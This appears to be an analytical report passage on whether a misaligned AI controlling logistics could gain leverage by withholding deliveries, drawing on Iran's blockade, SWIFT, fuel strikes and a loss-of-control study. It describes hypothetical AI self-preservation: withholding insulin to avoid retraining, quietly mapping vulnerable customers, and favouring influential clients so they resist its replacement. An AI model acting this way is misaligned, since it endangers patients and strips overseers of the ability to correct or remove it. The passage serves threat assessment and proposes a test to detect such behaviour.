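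The talks then stalled. On 8 November, Iran's foreign minister said mediators had not travelled since the American midterm elections (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran FM Says No Negotiations Since ‘Shock’ of US Midterms*, 2026). Four days later, Trump said the US no longer needed a deal and claimed to have secured the strait (Abdalla, *Trump says US no longer needs Iran deal*, 2026). The American blockade was still in place on 13 November (AsiaOne, *Oil prices set for second weekly decline*, 2026).

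Iran was still attacking tankers in early December, but November oil loadings in the Gulf had been above 80% of their pre-war level, according to AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026). After nine months, Iran had made the strait a central subject of negotiation and won a few weeks of relief. But it had no lasting agreement, and the blockade was choking off its own oil exports.

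An AI that stopped deliveries would be more exposed to counter-pressure than Iran, which could survive a blockade for months, because a model can't run without a server. Copies on other servers might survive, but they would not necessarily control any lorries.

### Central positions and ways round them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why some actors have this kind of leverage. Banks want to join the payment network that other banks already use, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

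Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send each other payment messages. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under pressure from the US and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Russia began building its own messaging system after Western politicians threatened to cut it off from SWIFT in 2014, and China launched a system for international payments in yuan in 2015. Neither has replaced SWIFT, so a central position can stay valuable for years after someone first exploits it.

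A planning system that serves many hauliers and wholesalers could identify which hospitals were low on stock and which customers had no other supplier. That information could be more useful to a misaligned AI than the ability to stop deliveries, because using it would not alert anyone.

An AI that runs a logistics hub doesn't have legal authority over it. The company that owns the system can change the AI's instructions, and a government can order the company to do so. The company and the government are also better placed than the AI to use the hub as a weapon. The AI has leverage only while they leave the AI in place or can't remove it.

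Open threats also encourage customers to set up alternatives to a hub. If a stoppage would cost a firm £100 million, a backup carrier that prevents the whole loss for £2 million a year is worth paying for once the firm thinks the yearly chance of a stoppage is above 2%. A firm that had put the chance at 1% would probably buy the backup after the first threat. A second carrier can start work much sooner than a rival to SWIFT could, though a second automated warehouse would take years to build.

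### Strikers and software

The British protesters and Brazilian truckers wanted cheaper fuel, which most drivers wanted too. An AI that withheld insulin to avoid being retrained would have trouble getting 87% support. It could make a more popular demand, such as lower delivery charges, but getting them would do little for its own aims unless it also gained people's loyalty.

Strikers are also hard to replace. A new tanker driver, for example, needs a lorry licence and training with dangerous goods. In 2012, the Unite union represented around 2,000 tanker drivers who supplied about 90% of Britain's filling stations. They never went on strike, but the threat of a strike and the government's advice to store fuel set off panic buying. A firm that already runs a second dispatch system alongside its AI can switch in hours, without negotiating with the AI. A firm without a second system may be worse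 off than a government facing a strike, because the AI may hold the only record of where its goods are.

Arresting strikers can also make them more popular, and governments have to respect their legal rights. Switching off software creates neither problem, though the service is lost. But unlike strikers, an AI has no rent to pay and could hold out as long as its servers ran.

An AI could keep influence longer by making no demands and remaining useful, especially if removing it would be too disruptive. Suppose a dispatch AI gives its most reliable service to the five customers who have the most say over a carrier's contracts. When the carrier considers replacing the AI, those customers object. The AI hasn't threatened them, and they may sincerely believe it is the best available. The AI would have allies to defend it, much as the truckers did, without having caused any shortages.

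This kind of influence has limits. To keep its position, the AI has to deliver goods such as insulin on time, so people still get most of what they want from it. It also can't ask for anything far outside its job without attracting attention. But small biases in who gets served first could add up over many years.

### When disruption amounts to lost control

People who can no longer stop or correct an AI have lost control of it, even if they don't obey it. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort such events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. In logistics, managers might switch off a dispatch system in a minute but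 need weeks to restore medicine deliveries.

The study divides events into three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great harm and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can eventually do it.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They classed eight of these as bounded and four as strict. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

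The study sets the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million in its 2017 outage, so a similar outage caused by an AI would count as deviation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, under which Maersk's losses alone would have made the outage a national-level event.

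Economic damage is a poor measure of persistence. Brazil's finance ministry put the cost of the 2018 strike at 15.9 billion reais (about $4 billion). An AI that caused the same damage would be well past the threshold even if people could stop it in ten days, while an AI that quietly diverted $2 million of medicine a month would take 58 years to reach it, even if nobody could correct the AI in that time. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, and accept that economic damage may not be the best measure. They also left gradual human disempowerment out of the study because it is so uncertain.

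A better test for deliveries would be whether people can stop the AI and restore essential supplies before anyone comes to serious harm. The event is a deviation if they can, and bounded loss of control if they can't and the shortage harms many people. Withholding deliveries alone is unlikely to cause strict loss of control, because some people would have their own food or find other ways to get it.

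Stix and colleagues also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it can be hard to tell when it happened. Suppose a wholesaler's customers hold ten days of stock, and the time the wholesaler needs to recover without its AI grows steadily from eight days to 30 over a decade as dispatchers leave. Before the end of the first year, recovery would take longer than the stock lasts, so switching off the AI would cause a shortage. Nothing would appear to have gone wrong, and the managers might not find out until they needed to switch the AI off.

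### What would change the assessment

The cases suggest that an AI could sometimes win a limited concession by withholding deliveries, but would struggle to turn that concession into lasting control. Quiet influence inside one firm seems easier to keep. However, few of the cases involve software, and none involves a coercer that could copy itself or falsify stock records.

This leverage would look much stronger if there were a documented case of managers finding that a logistics AI was pursuing its own aims and keeping it running because they couldn't replace it in time. Evidence that AI systems at rival firms could make and keep promises to one another would also strengthen the case. The leverage would look weaker if drills showed that most large wholesalers could switch to another system before their customers ran out of supplies.

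Researchers could also have a model run a simulated wholesaler for several months and then, in half the runs, let it discover that certain customers want to replace it. If the model undersupplied those customers by 2% in the ordinary runs and by 10% after the discovery, it would be using deliveries to protect itself or punish its critics. The researchers could also let it send messages and count how often it made open demands. They would need to hide that it was a test, since a model that suspected one might behave better than it would in a real warehouse.
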